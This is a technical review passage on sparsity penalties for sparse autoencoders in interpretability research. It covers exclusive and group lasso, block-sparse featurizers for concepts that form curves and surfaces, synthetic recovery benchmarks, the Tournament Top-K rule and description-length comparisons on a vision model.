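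Balance helps when the true classes are about the same size. MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits about equally common. On this dataset, the penalty raised the accuracy of k-means, a standard clustering method, from 52.6% to 57.3%, a moderate gain given standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.4 points. The method also had the highest average accuracy on the other eight datasets in the comparison, which also fit the assumption of balance better than most collections of text or images would.

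Some concepts in a language model, such as commas, appear far more often than others, such as koalas. With columns as groups, the exclusive penalty pushes every latent towards the same total activation, however common its concept is. Splitting a column with total T into two equal halves reduces the penalty from T² to T²/2, which saves 50 for a latent with a total of 10 and 5,000 for one with a total of 100. The incentive to split is therefore a hundred times as large for a concept that appears ten times as often at the same strength. It is strongest for the most common concepts, whether or not they have natural subdivisions.

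Grouping latents creates a different kind of balance by spreading the active latents across groups on each input. This suits a dictionary whose groups contain alternatives, such as one group for colours and another for shapes. When the right groups are unknown, Huang and Liu suggest assigning members at random. They prove that, with a suitable number of groups, this will probably spread the important variables about evenly. Random groups make the penalty easier to satisfy, but they contain no information about which latents are alternatives.

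Latents with equal total activation can also behave very differently. The columns (4, 0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) all have an exclusive penalty of 16, because the penalty depends only on each group's ℓ1 norm. It rises at the same rate whichever entry grows, so any preference for fewer active entries comes from the reconstruction term. Similarly, a latent that fires at strength 10 on ten inputs has the same total as one that fires at strength 0.1 on a thousand, so both have an exclusive penalty of 10,000. The first could be a precise detector, while the second looks more like background noise. The group penalty is about 32 for the first and 3 for the second, so on size alone it favours the second.

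## Which kinds of data each penalty assumes

Each penalty favors certain codes, but it leads to the right concepts only if real activations have a matching structure. When each group is a set of latents on one input, a group penalty suits concepts that each need several coordinates, and an exclusive penalty suits mutually exclusive concepts.

### Concepts as curves and surfaces

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, treat any method of decomposing activations as a hypothesis about how the activations arose. They take over a model from Bhalla and colleagues in which each concept is a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface, and an activation is the sum of one point from each concept present:

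x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

For example, an image patch with a curved edge in shade might combine a point on a circle of edge orientations with a point on a curve of brightness levels. Here s is small because most concepts are absent from most inputs.

An SAE must then identify which concepts are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Only the first task requires sparsity. The ordinary penalty applies to every coordinate, so it also penalizes positions that take two or three coordinates to describe.

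The model also differs from a mixture, in which each activation comes from a single concept. A mixture could assign the patch to edges or to shade, but could not add the two. Fel and colleagues point out that the weights in a fitted mixture represent uncertainty about which concept produced the activation, not how much of each is present.

To get from manifolds to groups of latents, Fel and colleagues also assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, b. This is stricter than assuming that the manifold itself has few dimensions, because a curved manifold can span more dimensions than it has. One number is enough to locate a point on a curve, but a circle spans two dimensions, a helix spans three, and a more tangled curve could span hundreds. They expect trained networks to avoid such tangled curves because large subspaces would overlap and interfere,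 but they don't prove it.

### From on-or-off blocks to a charge per block

Their Proposition 1 derives a penalty from this model. Give each concept a block of b latents whose directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose that the dictionary is already known. Each block is independently off with probability 1 − p and on with probability p. When a block is on, its b coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius R and volume V. The activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable code follows in four steps:

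1. An inactive block multiplies the code's prior probability by 1 − p. An active one multiplies it by p/V, because the probability p is spread over the volume V.
2. The negative logarithm of the prior for a code with s active blocks is therefore a constant plus s × ln((1 − p)V/p).
3. Because the noise is Gaussian, the negative logarithm of the activation's probability given the code is a constant plus ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ².
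4. The most probable code minimises the sum of the two. Multiplying by σ² gives

½‖x − x̂‖² + λs, with λ = σ² ln((1 − p)V/p)

The result is a reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. The penalty depends on the block's size but not on the position inside it. For p = 0.01 and R = 3 (in multiples of the noise level σ), the penalty is 6.4σ² for a block of one latent, 7.9σ² for two and 9.3σ² for three. A concept that needs three coordinates therefore has a penalty of 9.3σ² as one block, but 19.2σ² as three separate latents.

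The value of λ depends on the unit of measurement, because Step 1 compares a probability for inactive blocks with a probability density for active ones. In units 30 times as large, R becomes 0.1, and the penalty for an active block of three latents becomes negative, at −0.9σ². The proof therefore supports penalizing the number of active blocks much better than it supports any particular value of λ.

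It also doesn't use the manifolds' curvature. If a concept forms a circle, its points lie on the rim of a disc, but the prior makes every point of the disc equally likely. Strictly, the proposition matches block sparsity to a sum of flat subspaces.

The group penalty arises in a similar way. If the probability density of a block falls exponentially with its ℓ2 norm, its negative logarithm is proportional to that norm, and summing over blocks gives the group penalty. Fel and colleagues also note that a Gaussian density for active blocks keeps the penalty per block and adds a ridge penalty.

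### Why only the length of a block counts

The same subspace has many possible sets of axes. If we rotate a block's directions and its coordinates together, every reconstruction stays the same, so a penalty on the concept itself should stay the same too. A rotation can carry any point in the block to any other point at the same distance from zero, so the penalty must depend only on the ℓ2 norm of the block's coordinates.

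Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. The ℓ1 norm is 1 for a day on one of the axes and 1.41 for a day halfway between them, so rotating the axes changes which days are penalized most. The exclusive penalty depends even more on the axes, with values of 1 and 2 for the same two days. The ℓ2 norm is 1 for every day.

The group penalty stays the same when the latents in a block are rotated, so it doesn't distinguish a latent that represents one concept from a latent that mixes several. This is an advantage for data that lie on a circle, where no axis is more meaningful than another. It is a weakness when a block contains separate concepts, such as "starts with S" and "short", because each concept has its own axis and the penalty doesn't favor latents that align with those axes.

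### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too slow in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Like an SAE, they all rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, but they choose the weights differently.

- The Vanilla version has separate encoder and decoder weights. It computes the scores for every block and keeps the k blocks with the largest ℓ2 norms, which makes it a TopK rule for blocks. A limit on the size of each block's directions stops training from distorting this ranking.
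- The Grassmannian version uses the same selection rule, but the directions in a block must be perpendicular and of length 1. The encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned scale. Training restores the perpendicular directions every 20 steps.
- The Group Lasso version has separate weights again. It replaces the fixed k with the block soft-threshold, which is the group lasso's shrinkage step built into the encoder. This reduces each block's ℓ2 norm by a threshold θ, or sets the block to zero if its norm is smaller than θ. Each block learns its own θ, and the training objective includes the group penalty.

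With k = 2 and θ = 1, the two selection rules treat three blocks as follows:

| Scores | ℓ2 norm | Keep two blocks | Soft-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| (−2, 1) | 2.24 | (−2, 1) | (−1.11, 0.55) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both rules preserve a surviving block's direction, but only the soft-threshold shortens the block. Fel and colleagues apply the group penalty only when the number of active blocks exceeds a target, so their Group Lasso version doesn't quite minimise the standard group lasso objective.

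None of the three uses ReLU. ReLU would rule out negative coordinates, so a block with two perpendicular directions could represent only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. But without ReLU, a single latent in a block has no fixed meaning, so a researcher has to read the block's norm as the strength of the concept and its direction as the position on the manifold.

### Why separate charges shatter a circle

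Fel and colleagues argue that an ordinary sparsity penalty shatters a curved concept even when training works perfectly. Representing the concept faithfully takes b active latents, but representing a short stretch of it takes about one. If the limit on activity is tight enough, the best code therefore has a separate latent for each stretch. Their argument is verbal, but we can check it on a circle of radius 1.

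Suppose latent activations cannot be negative. Four latents, pointing in both directions along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point in a plane exactly. Twelve latents spaced 30° apart can also do so if the two nearest to the point are active. The nearest latent alone can approximate the point, since its direction is at most 15° away.

| Code | Active latents | Mean squared error | Mean ℓ1 norm |
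|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Twelve latents, two nearest active | 2 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Twelve latents, nearest one active | 1 | 0.023 | 0.99 |

If every active latent adds a penalty of λ, the last code has a total loss of λ + 0.023 and the others have 2λ. Shattering therefore gives a lower loss whenever λ exceeds 0.023, and with 100 latents this threshold falls to about 0.0003. Under the ℓ1 penalty, twelve latents give a lower loss than four even when both reconstruct the circle perfectly. Shattering has no such advantage over a block of two latents without ReLU, because the block reconstructs the whole circle and is penalized only once.

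The argument therefore holds for a circle, with two qualifications. With a very small penalty per latent, the four-latent code still ranks first. The twelve-latent codes also use more of the dictionary, and a narrow SAE may need those latents for other concepts. The middle row of the table resembles the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in trained SAEs, where many latents cover overlapping stretches.

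Fel and colleagues cite curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 as an example of the same effect. Both the SAE latents and the network's own neurons divide up the range of curve orientations. The network's training used no SAE penalty, so a mismatched penalty cannot be the only cause of shattering.

### One member from every group

The exclusive penalty also corresponds to a prior, though not a very informative one. Minimising the penalty amounts to assuming that every way of dividing a given total activation among a group's members is equally likely, and that a code's probability density falls as the total grows, as a bell curve falls away from its centre. This prior does not make the members mutually exclusive, so the sparsity comes from the way the penalty interacts with the reconstruction error.

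The exclusive penalty approximates a rule that exactly one member of each group is active, so it would suit data with a fixed set of attributes that each take one value on every input. Words partly fit this description, since every word has one first letter and usually one part of speech in a given sentence. Campbell and Allen give the example of an index fund that needs at least one stock from every sector. They contrast this with the group lasso, which assumes that only a few groups matter.

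Their chemistry example is closer to an SAE because it uses a dictionary. A sample's spectrum is the sum of its molecules' spectra, each of which can shift slightly left or right. Campbell and Allen built a dictionary of 33 molecules in 11 positions each and made each molecule a group, since only one of its positions can be correct. When they estimated the concentrations in a simulated sample, the mean squared error was 1.07 with the exclusive lasso and 2.09 with the ordinary lasso. But the ordinary lasso reconstructed the spectrum better, with about 40% less prediction error. A code can therefore fit its data well using the wrong entries, which is the main danger in judging an SAE by its reconstruction.

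The exclusive lasso did little better than a much simpler method, which picks the position that correlates best with the spectrum. The simpler method had an error of 1.16 (standard error 0.23). Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing the groups.

### When the exclusive lasso finds the right variables

Campbell and Allen also state a theorem about recovery. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of known variables plus Gaussian noise, and that only some of the variables truly matter. The exclusive lasso should then select exactly the true variables with probability at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of observations, under these conditions:

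- The groups are known, do not overlap, and contain exactly one true variable each.
- Some penalty weight produces an estimate with exactly one variable per group.
- No true variable is close to a combination of the other true ones.
- The true variables cannot imitate a false one too closely. The test is roughly to regress each false variable on the true ones and add up the absolute coefficients. The sum must stay below a limit.
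- The absolute values of the true coefficients have a large enough sum.

The ordinary lasso has a similar limit on imitation, of 1. The exclusive lasso's limit can approach the number of groups when the true variables are perpendicular and have length 1, so the exclusive lasso should tolerate much more correlation.

The last condition is too weak for the theorem to hold as stated. Suppose all variables are perpendicular and there are two groups of 50. The true coefficient is 100 in one group and 0.001 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The coefficients sum to enough to meet the condition, but selection in the second group is almost random because the noise is so much larger than the coefficient, so it picks the correct variable only about once in 50 tries. The proof applies a probability bound at a negative threshold, where the bound is not valid. A correct theorem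 would require a minimum coefficient size in every group.

Campbell and Allen's simulations are better evidence. They used 100 variables in five groups, with one true variable in each:

| Correlation within / between groups | Exclusive lasso | Lasso | Lasso, best variable per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 4.40 | 2.54 | 3.82 |
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 4.86 | 3.24 | 4.30 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.00 | 4.40 | 4.60 |

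Each number is the average count of true variables found, out of five. For the last column, the researchers also gave the ordinary lasso the groups, which closed between a third and three quarters of the gap. In further simulations, the exclusive lasso did worse when the true coefficients differed in size, as the counterexample suggests.

### What changes when the dictionary is learned

Proposition 1 and the exclusive lasso theorem both take the dictionary as given, so they describe how to encode an input after training. When the exclusive lasso is applied to an SAE, the entries of the activation are the observations and the latents are the variables. Because every group contributes one latent, the number of groups equals the number of active latents. An SAE with 16,000 latents and 32 active at a time would need 32 groups of 500 alternatives, with exactly one alternative from each group present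 in every input, and few attributes of text or images have that form.

During training, the directions can change, and this helps in one respect. A statistician must know the groups in advance, but an SAE can learn which concepts to put in each one. Suppose every image shows a red or blue object that is either round or square, with all four combinations equally common and every active latent at strength 1. The average penalties are:

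| Groups | Group penalty | Exclusive penalty |
|---|---|---|
| {red, blue} and {round, square} | 2 | 2 |
| {red, round} and {blue, square} | 1.71 | 3 |

The exclusive penalty favours grouping alternatives, while the group penalty favours grouping concepts that can occur on the same input. In principle, training with either penalty can therefore find suitable groups. But training adjusts weights gradually, and swapping two concepts between groups may mean passing through worse codes.

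The same freedom would let the SAE replace its four latents with one for each combination, such as "red and round", at strength 1.41. This would cut the ℓ1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. If alternatives share a group, the exclusive penalty would stay at 2, so correctly chosen groups remove the incentive to learn combinations. If red and round share a group, the exclusive penalty on red round objects would fall from 4 to 2. Absorption also changes the directions, so a proof that assumes a fixed dictionary cannot rule it out.

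### When the assumptions fail

If the exclusive lasso's groups are wrong, one group may contain two true variables and another none. The penalty then suppresses one of the true variables in the first group and still selects a false one from the second. Campbell and Allen also note that, because the method always selects something from every group, a false variable necessarily replaces any true variable it leaves out. Kong and colleagues extend the penalty to overlapping groups, which would let a latent compete in several groups, but someone still has to choose the groups.

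Concepts that really occur together cause a different problem. If two members of a group have perpendicular directions and equal scores, the exclusive lasso shrinks both equally and never eliminates either, however strong the penalty. For example, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduces scores of (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5).

Campbell and Allen also ran simulations with seven true variables in five groups, two of which contained two each. At the highest correlation, the exclusive lasso selected an average of 6.7 true variables and 0.3 false ones. The two averages add up to seven in every setting they tried, which suggests that they fixed the number of selected variables at seven. In their earlier preprint, where they used a standard statistical criterion to set the penalty weight, the same setup gave averages of 6.8 true variables and 6.3 false ones. The penalty can keep two true variables in the same group,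 but it does not reliably separate them from false ones.

The critical assumption behind block sparsity is that blocks activate independently. If two one-dimensional concepts always appear together, a single block can represent both and incur one penalty instead of two. The block's norm then shows that something is present, but identifying the dominant concept requires the block's direction.

Blocks that are too large extend this problem to unrelated concepts. Suppose koalas and commas need one dimension each and the blocks have two. Putting both in one polysemantic block leaves the reconstruction perfect and frees another block, even if koalas and commas never occur together. The penalty in Proposition 1 would discourage this because it grows with block size. With the values computed above, merging two concepts lowers the total penalty only if they occur together on more than about a quarter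 of the inputs that contain either. But all three featurizers use one block size throughout, so they have no smaller blocks with a lower penalty. Fel and colleagues found that oversized blocks leave some of their capacity unused in a real vision model, which is reassuring but does not show that the part in use belongs to one concept.

Blocks that are too small still cause shattering, but in a milder form. A sphere spans three dimensions, so blocks of two latents can represent it only by combining blocks or covering it in pieces. Fel and colleagues suspect that plain block sparsity would suit language and video poorly, and suggest that hierarchical, temporal or overlapping concepts need other structures.

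### Whether sparsity separates concepts at all

A neuroscience theory challenges a premise that all these penalties share. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that non-negative activity and low energy use explain why the brain has distinct functional cell types, such as cells that respond only to location. It reports that sparsity constraints do not produce the same separation.

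Their first theorem concerns independent factors that vary evenly around zero and neurons that are linear functions of them. Since a neuron's activity can't be negative, each neuron needs a baseline high enough to offset the lowest value of its linear function. If two factors, e₁ and e₂, are uniform between −1 and 1, neurons that each respond to one factor need a baseline of 1, while neurons that respond to 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ each need a baseline of 1.4. The average energy (the sum of the squared activities) is 2.67 for the separate neurons and 4.59 for the mixed ones.

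Whittington and colleagues count neurons as disentangled if each responds to only one factor, and they allow several neurons to share a factor. Their theorem is therefore about monosemanticity and does not rule out splitting. It also does not extend to most SAEs. In a later correction to their second theorem, which covers networks that must reconstruct mixed data, they added the assumption that activity is a linear function of the factors, which does not hold for SAE latents with ReLU. Without this assumption, they found a mixed code using ReLU that needs only half the energy of the best linear one.

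The evidence against sparsity comes from networks trained on six independent, uniform factors. Such factors are almost never zero, unlike the concepts an SAE looks for. To see how much this matters, take two uniform factors again, but let each be present on only a fraction of inputs and zero otherwise. One code gives each factor its own latent. The other rotates the two latents by 45°, so that both respond equally to both factors. Negative values are allowed. The table shows the average ℓ1 penalty:

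| Each factor present on | Separate latents | Mixed latents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.050 | 0.070 |

When the factors are always present, the ℓ1 penalty is lower for a code that mixes them, which fits what Whittington and colleagues observed. Separate latents have the lower penalty once each factor is present in fewer than about 88% of inputs, and when each is present in 5%, the mixed code's penalty is 39% higher. Their objection therefore does not apply to independent, rare concepts. Concepts in a hierarchy are not independent, so absorption can still occur.

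The objection does apply inside a block, because an active block's coordinates vary continuously and are rarely zero, much like the factors in Whittington and colleagues' experiment. If a block contains two distinct concepts that usually occur together, sparsity will not separate them. Requiring latents to be non-negative might, but the block-sparse featurizers allow negative values so that they can represent whole circles.

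## Tests on synthetic data with known concepts

Synthetic data lets researchers check an SAE's latents against a complete list of the true concepts, which nobody has for a real network. They choose a direction or manifold for each concept, pick a few concepts for each input, and add up their contributions to make an artificial activation. They train the SAE on only these sums, then match each true concept to a latent or block and measure how much of the concept it recovers.

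### Scoring recovery

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the concepts behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each synthetic activation combines about 20 of 3,200 random directions. Three common types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in these activations but found almost none of the directions, while a TopK SAE found nearly all of them in one version of the data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when an SAE has fewer active latents than there are concepts present, latents that mix concepts can reconstruct the data better than latents with exactly the right directions.

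*SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs each dictionary direction with at most one true direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and scores the SAE by the pairs' average absolute cosine similarity. If the SAE has more latents than there are concepts, this score leaves out the spare latents, so it can miss a concept split across several latents. A separate uniqueness score, the share of latents that track different concepts, would reveal the split. Chanin also uses the benchmark's F1 score, which measures how well each latent's firing predicts its closest concept and falls when the latent is polysemantic.

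No single direction represents a circle or a sphere, so Fel and colleagues score whole blocks:

1. Match each concept to the block whose firing best predicts when the concept is present.
2. Keep only the inputs that contain the concept.
3. Compare the block's contribution m̂ with the concept's true contribution m, whose average is m̄:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the block does no better than always returning the average.

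### Recovering known curves and surfaces

Fel and colleagues built 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets). Each had a random orientation. All had the same average size, because larger concepts would otherwise dominate training. Every activation was the sum of random points on four randomly chosen concepts, with no noise. The dimensions of the concepts' subspaces add up to about 240, so the subspaces have to overlap.

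The three block-sparse featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. The ceiling was about 0.99, the score of a least-squares fit that starts from the true subspaces of the concepts present. Fel and colleagues also tested an ordinary TopK SAE and two other methods that use small subspaces, SMixAE and MFA:

| Method | Mean R² | Mean R² after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | |
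| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The changes made each method more like a block-sparse featurizer. For SMixAE, the researchers allowed negative values and selected the top blocks separately for each input. MFA is a mixture model, so they replaced its weighted average of subspaces with a sum. The improvements suggest that block sparsity matters more than the other details of the three featurizers.

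The study scored the SAE on its best latents for each concept, using as many latents as the concept has dimensions. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls this an advantage for the SAE. This is more generous than scoring one latent, but an SAE that splits a circle into twelve latents would still score poorly on its best two, even if all twelve together reconstruct the circle well. The 0.53 therefore measures how compactly the SAE represents a concept more than how much information it keeps.

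The scores are also somewhat optimistic for every method, because each is the best result from a sweep over the number of active blocks, the number of blocks and their size. Researchers couldn't choose settings by measuring recovery on real activations, because the true concepts are unknown.

### How much depends on the sparsity limit

Ordinary latents can represent a multidimensional concept compactly if enough of them are allowed to be active. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) built each activation from four of 256 concepts, each with between 1 and 16 dimensions, and added a little noise. They counted the TopK SAE latents that supply 90% of a concept's reconstruction, and the blocks needed to span 90% of the concept's subspace.

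| Dimensions of the concept | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, 64 active latents | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| TopK SAE, 32 active latents | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Four active blocks of 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Four active blocks of 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per dimension. A compact code needs two because latents can't be negative, so each axis takes one latent for each direction. Shattering appeared only with 32 active latents and 16-dimensional concepts, when a single concept could use half of the active latents. In that setting, the SAE used hundreds of latents for each concept but explained only 47% of the variance in those concepts.

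Raising the limit on active latents can also make recovery worse. In Bhalla and colleagues' earlier benchmark, which mixed 48 curved and straight concepts, a small set of latents recovered each concept best when about four latents were active per input. At higher limits, many redundant latents fired for each point.

Blocks were less accurate than the SAE on one-dimensional concepts. Blocks of 16 explained 97.8% of the variance and blocks of 8 explained 91.6%, while the SAE explained at least 99.5%.

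### The Manifold Zoo

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) studied the Grassmannian version in more detail on a similar dataset called the Manifold Zoo. It has 64 straight and 64 curved concepts in 128 dimensions, with four concepts in each of 300,000 samples. In one version of the data the concepts occur independently, and in the other some tend to occur together.

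Their featurizer has 256 blocks of three latents and keeps the four blocks with the largest norms, so the settings fit the data about as well as possible. They compared it with an SAE with the same number of parameters. They also tried two methods that sort the SAE's latents into groups after training, using statistics on which ones fire together.

| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
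|---|---|---|
| SAE, raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The grouping methods lose accuracy on the correlated data because latents for different concepts also fire together, so the methods can merge two concepts into one. The blocks form during training and don't require statistics on which latents fire together.

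The raw SAE score is low partly because the comparison appears to use one latent per concept. A latent that can't be negative captures at most half the variance of a segment centred on zero, a quarter of a circle's and a sixth of a sphere's. By a rough calculation, the best possible average on this mix of concepts is about 0.35. The grouped scores are a fairer comparison, and on that measure blocks score 0.12 higher on independent concepts and 0.18 higher on correlated ones.

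The blocks can't score 1 either, because each block reads its subspace from the whole activation and so picks up a little of the other three concepts. A randomly oriented concept has on average 3/128 of its squared length inside a three-dimensional block. If all concepts have the same average size, the other three add an error of 3 × 3/128, or about 0.07, so a block with exactly the right subspace scores about 0.93.

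### Concepts that split between blocks

Much of the remaining gap comes from concepts that no single block recovers. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers on the same data with different random seeds and counted how many blocks each concept needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Each concept needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight, and they counted more than eight as a failure. Single blocks almost always recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori, but results for the other shapes varied from seed to seed. The pattern was similar on the correlated data, so correlation between concepts is not the main cause.

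Every concept fitted into one block in at least one of the ten runs, so concepts that split across blocks are not too complicated for one block. Splitting also has a different cause from shattering in an SAE. The sparsity penalty can favour shattering, whereas a split here usually makes the reconstruction worse. For example, suppose two blocks each hold one axis of a circle, and only the block with the larger value fires. The first block alone has an R² of 0.41 and the two together reach 0.82, while one block with both axes could reach 1 without interference.

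Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting. Even with exactly as many blocks as concepts, some concepts used two. Raising the number of active blocks increased splitting, and with eight active blocks every concept split. A likely reason is that an input with four concepts can use two blocks for each without exceeding the eight allowed.

Dalili and Mahdavi found that their blocks of 16 rarely split, even though they would have counted two perpendicular halves as two blocks. They used flat concepts, separate encoder weights and about 12 million activations, and any of these differences might explain the better result.

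### How a split forms

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the same concept around the third epoch (pass through the data). The overlap between their subspaces rose to about twice that of random pairs, then fell until the subspaces were almost perpendicular.

The researchers suggest that both blocks first learn the concept's strongest directions of variation. Each block then learns only from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once each block covers something the other misses, removing either would increase the error, so training keeps both.

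They say they don't fully understand the process, and the explanation doesn't fully account for why a block fails to learn a whole circle. A block of three latents can represent one. When a block that has learned only one axis fires alone, the missing axis remains in the error, which should push the block to learn it. This may fail because the paired blocks fire together more often than chance, and on those inputs the partner already supplies the missing part. Two standard training techniques, an auxiliary loss for unused latents and a gradual change in k, contributed little to splitting.

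### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy adds competition between blocks to the group sparsity within them. They took inspiration from OrtSAE, which penalizes similar latent directions, but found that penalizing all pairs was expensive and too strict early in training. Their rule, Tournament Top-K, compares blocks only when they compete for a place on the same input:

1. Train with ordinary TopK for about 16 epochs, so that the blocks can begin to specialise.
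2. For each input, sort the blocks by norm and accept the largest.
3. Take the next block. If its overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block. Otherwise, accept it.
4. Repeat until k blocks have a place.
5. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins beats the other in all later duels, even on inputs where its norm is smaller.

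The measure of overlap counts only the directions that the blocks actually use. For example, suppose that k = 3 and that blocks A and B overlap by 0.3:

| Block | Norm | Ordinary TopK | Tournament Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | Keep | Keep |
| B | 1.5 | Keep | Skip |
| C | 1.2 | Keep | Keep |
| D | 0.9 | Drop | Keep |

The rule needs two thresholds because many pairs overlap early in training and later settle on different concepts. An overlap above 0.1 indicates a true split only about a third of the time, so losing one duel has no lasting effect. If two blocks do share a concept, they take turns winning on different inputs, and each must reconstruct the whole concept without the other. They become more alike as a result, and their overlap rises past 0.5, which no pair reached under ordinary training. Blocks with different concepts don't converge in this way, and their overlap stays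 below 0.5.

On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90, cutting failures by more than half. (This 0.77 is a share of concepts and matches the mean R² in the earlier table only by coincidence.) Jerpelea and Ananthram developed the thresholds on the same kind of data, where they could see which splits were real, so other data may need different values.

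Tournament Top-K uses the current overlap between blocks to determine which ones compete, whereas the exclusive penalty needs groups chosen in advance. The tournament also removes the loser completely without shrinking the winner. If A and B were one group under the exclusive penalty, a weight of 0.5 would reduce their norms from 2 and 1.5 to 1.13 and 0.63, leaving both active. Removing B would take a weight of at least 3, which would shrink A to 0.5 or less. The tournament also doesn't require a winner in every group, since blocks that don't reach the top k stay at zero.

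The tournament makes blocks compete for the same input and eventually favours one block for the whole concept, whereas an exclusive penalty on each latent's inputs favours dividing the concept.

### Blocks with room for several concepts

Jerpelea and Ananthram also found the opposite problem, with up to three straight-line concepts sharing one block. This sharing barely lowers the recovery score if the score is computed only on inputs that contain the concept, as in Fel and colleagues' version. With the interference calculated above, a block that holds three unrelated segments would score about 0.88 on each, compared with 0.93 for a block that holds only one. High recovery of segments is therefore weak evidence that their blocks are monosemantic.

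Smaller blocks for simpler concepts should help, so the researchers mixed blocks of one, two and three latents. Ordinary TopK favoured the largest blocks because they tend to have larger norms. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the smallest ones instead. They also tried subtracting an amount proportional to the block's size, similar to the size-dependent penalty in Fel and colleagues' Proposition 1, but this failed too. With concepts assigned well, the mixed blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training didn't find such an assignment. Once a block had learned a concept, moving that concept to another block would have raised the loss for a long time.

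Dalili and Mahdavi instead kept blocks of equal size and penalized the number of dimensions each one uses. In blocks of ten latents, this reduced the average number used for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks for eight-dimensional concepts still used 7.9. The penalty helped, but most blocks for simple concepts still used several more dimensions than they needed.

### What the synthetic data leaves out

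Fel and colleagues' data and the Manifold Zoo follow the model that block sparsity assumes, so the results show that training can often find this structure where it exists, but not that real activations have it. Both Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis.

Real inputs also don't all contain exactly four concepts, so a fixed k will be too low for some and too high for others. The Manifold Zoo suggests that setting k too high leads to splitting. A soft threshold lets the number of active blocks vary, but Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiments on splitting all used a fixed k.

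None of these experiments trains an SAE with the exclusive penalty, so its tendency to divide concepts rests on the earlier arithmetic.

The manifold datasets have no hierarchies like "starts with S" and "short" either. *SynthSAEBench* includes hierarchies among its 16,384 concepts, but each concept is a single direction, so it doesn't test the recovery of curves and surfaces. The lack of hierarchies in the manifold datasets matters particularly for Tournament Top-K. When a "short" latent absorbs part of "starts with S", the two latents' directions begin to overlap. If the overlap passed the threshold, the rule would let only the stronger latent fire on "short", which would switch off the "starts with S" latent and complete the absorption.

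## Blocks of latents in real vision models

Without a list of the true concepts, researchers need indirect ways to tell whether a block of latents in a trained network holds one. Fel and colleagues compared methods by how briefly they describe a network's activations. Most of their experiments use DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images. It divides an image into 196 patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers.

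### Description length

Reconstruction accuracy alone can't be used to rank the methods, because it improves with more blocks in the dictionary, more active blocks or larger blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore fixed the accuracy and counted the bits needed to reach it. To choose that accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to simple classifiers trained on the original activations. Performance at recognising and outlining objects barely fell until R² dropped below about 0.8, while estimating depth required about 0.9. The main comparison allowed an error of 20% of the variance (R² = 0.8).

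The description of an activation has four parts:

- The selection records which k of the G blocks are active. It takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G.
- The code gives the coordinates inside the active blocks. A coordinate with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the allowed error, so a coordinate that hardly varies costs almost nothing.
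- The residual is whatever the blocks fail to reconstruct, and the same formula gives its cost.
- The dictionary holds the directions themselves. All the patches share its cost.

Suppose an SAE has 8,192 blocks of three latents and activates 16 blocks per patch. Specifying which blocks are active takes 164 bits. An SAE with the same 24,576 latents and 48 of them active needs 497 bits, because each active latent has to be identified separately. Blocks therefore save 333 bits per patch, or about two thirds. The saving is real only if the three latents in a block are useful together. If an input needs one latent from each of 48 different blocks, 16 blocks can't supply them all and the residual grows.

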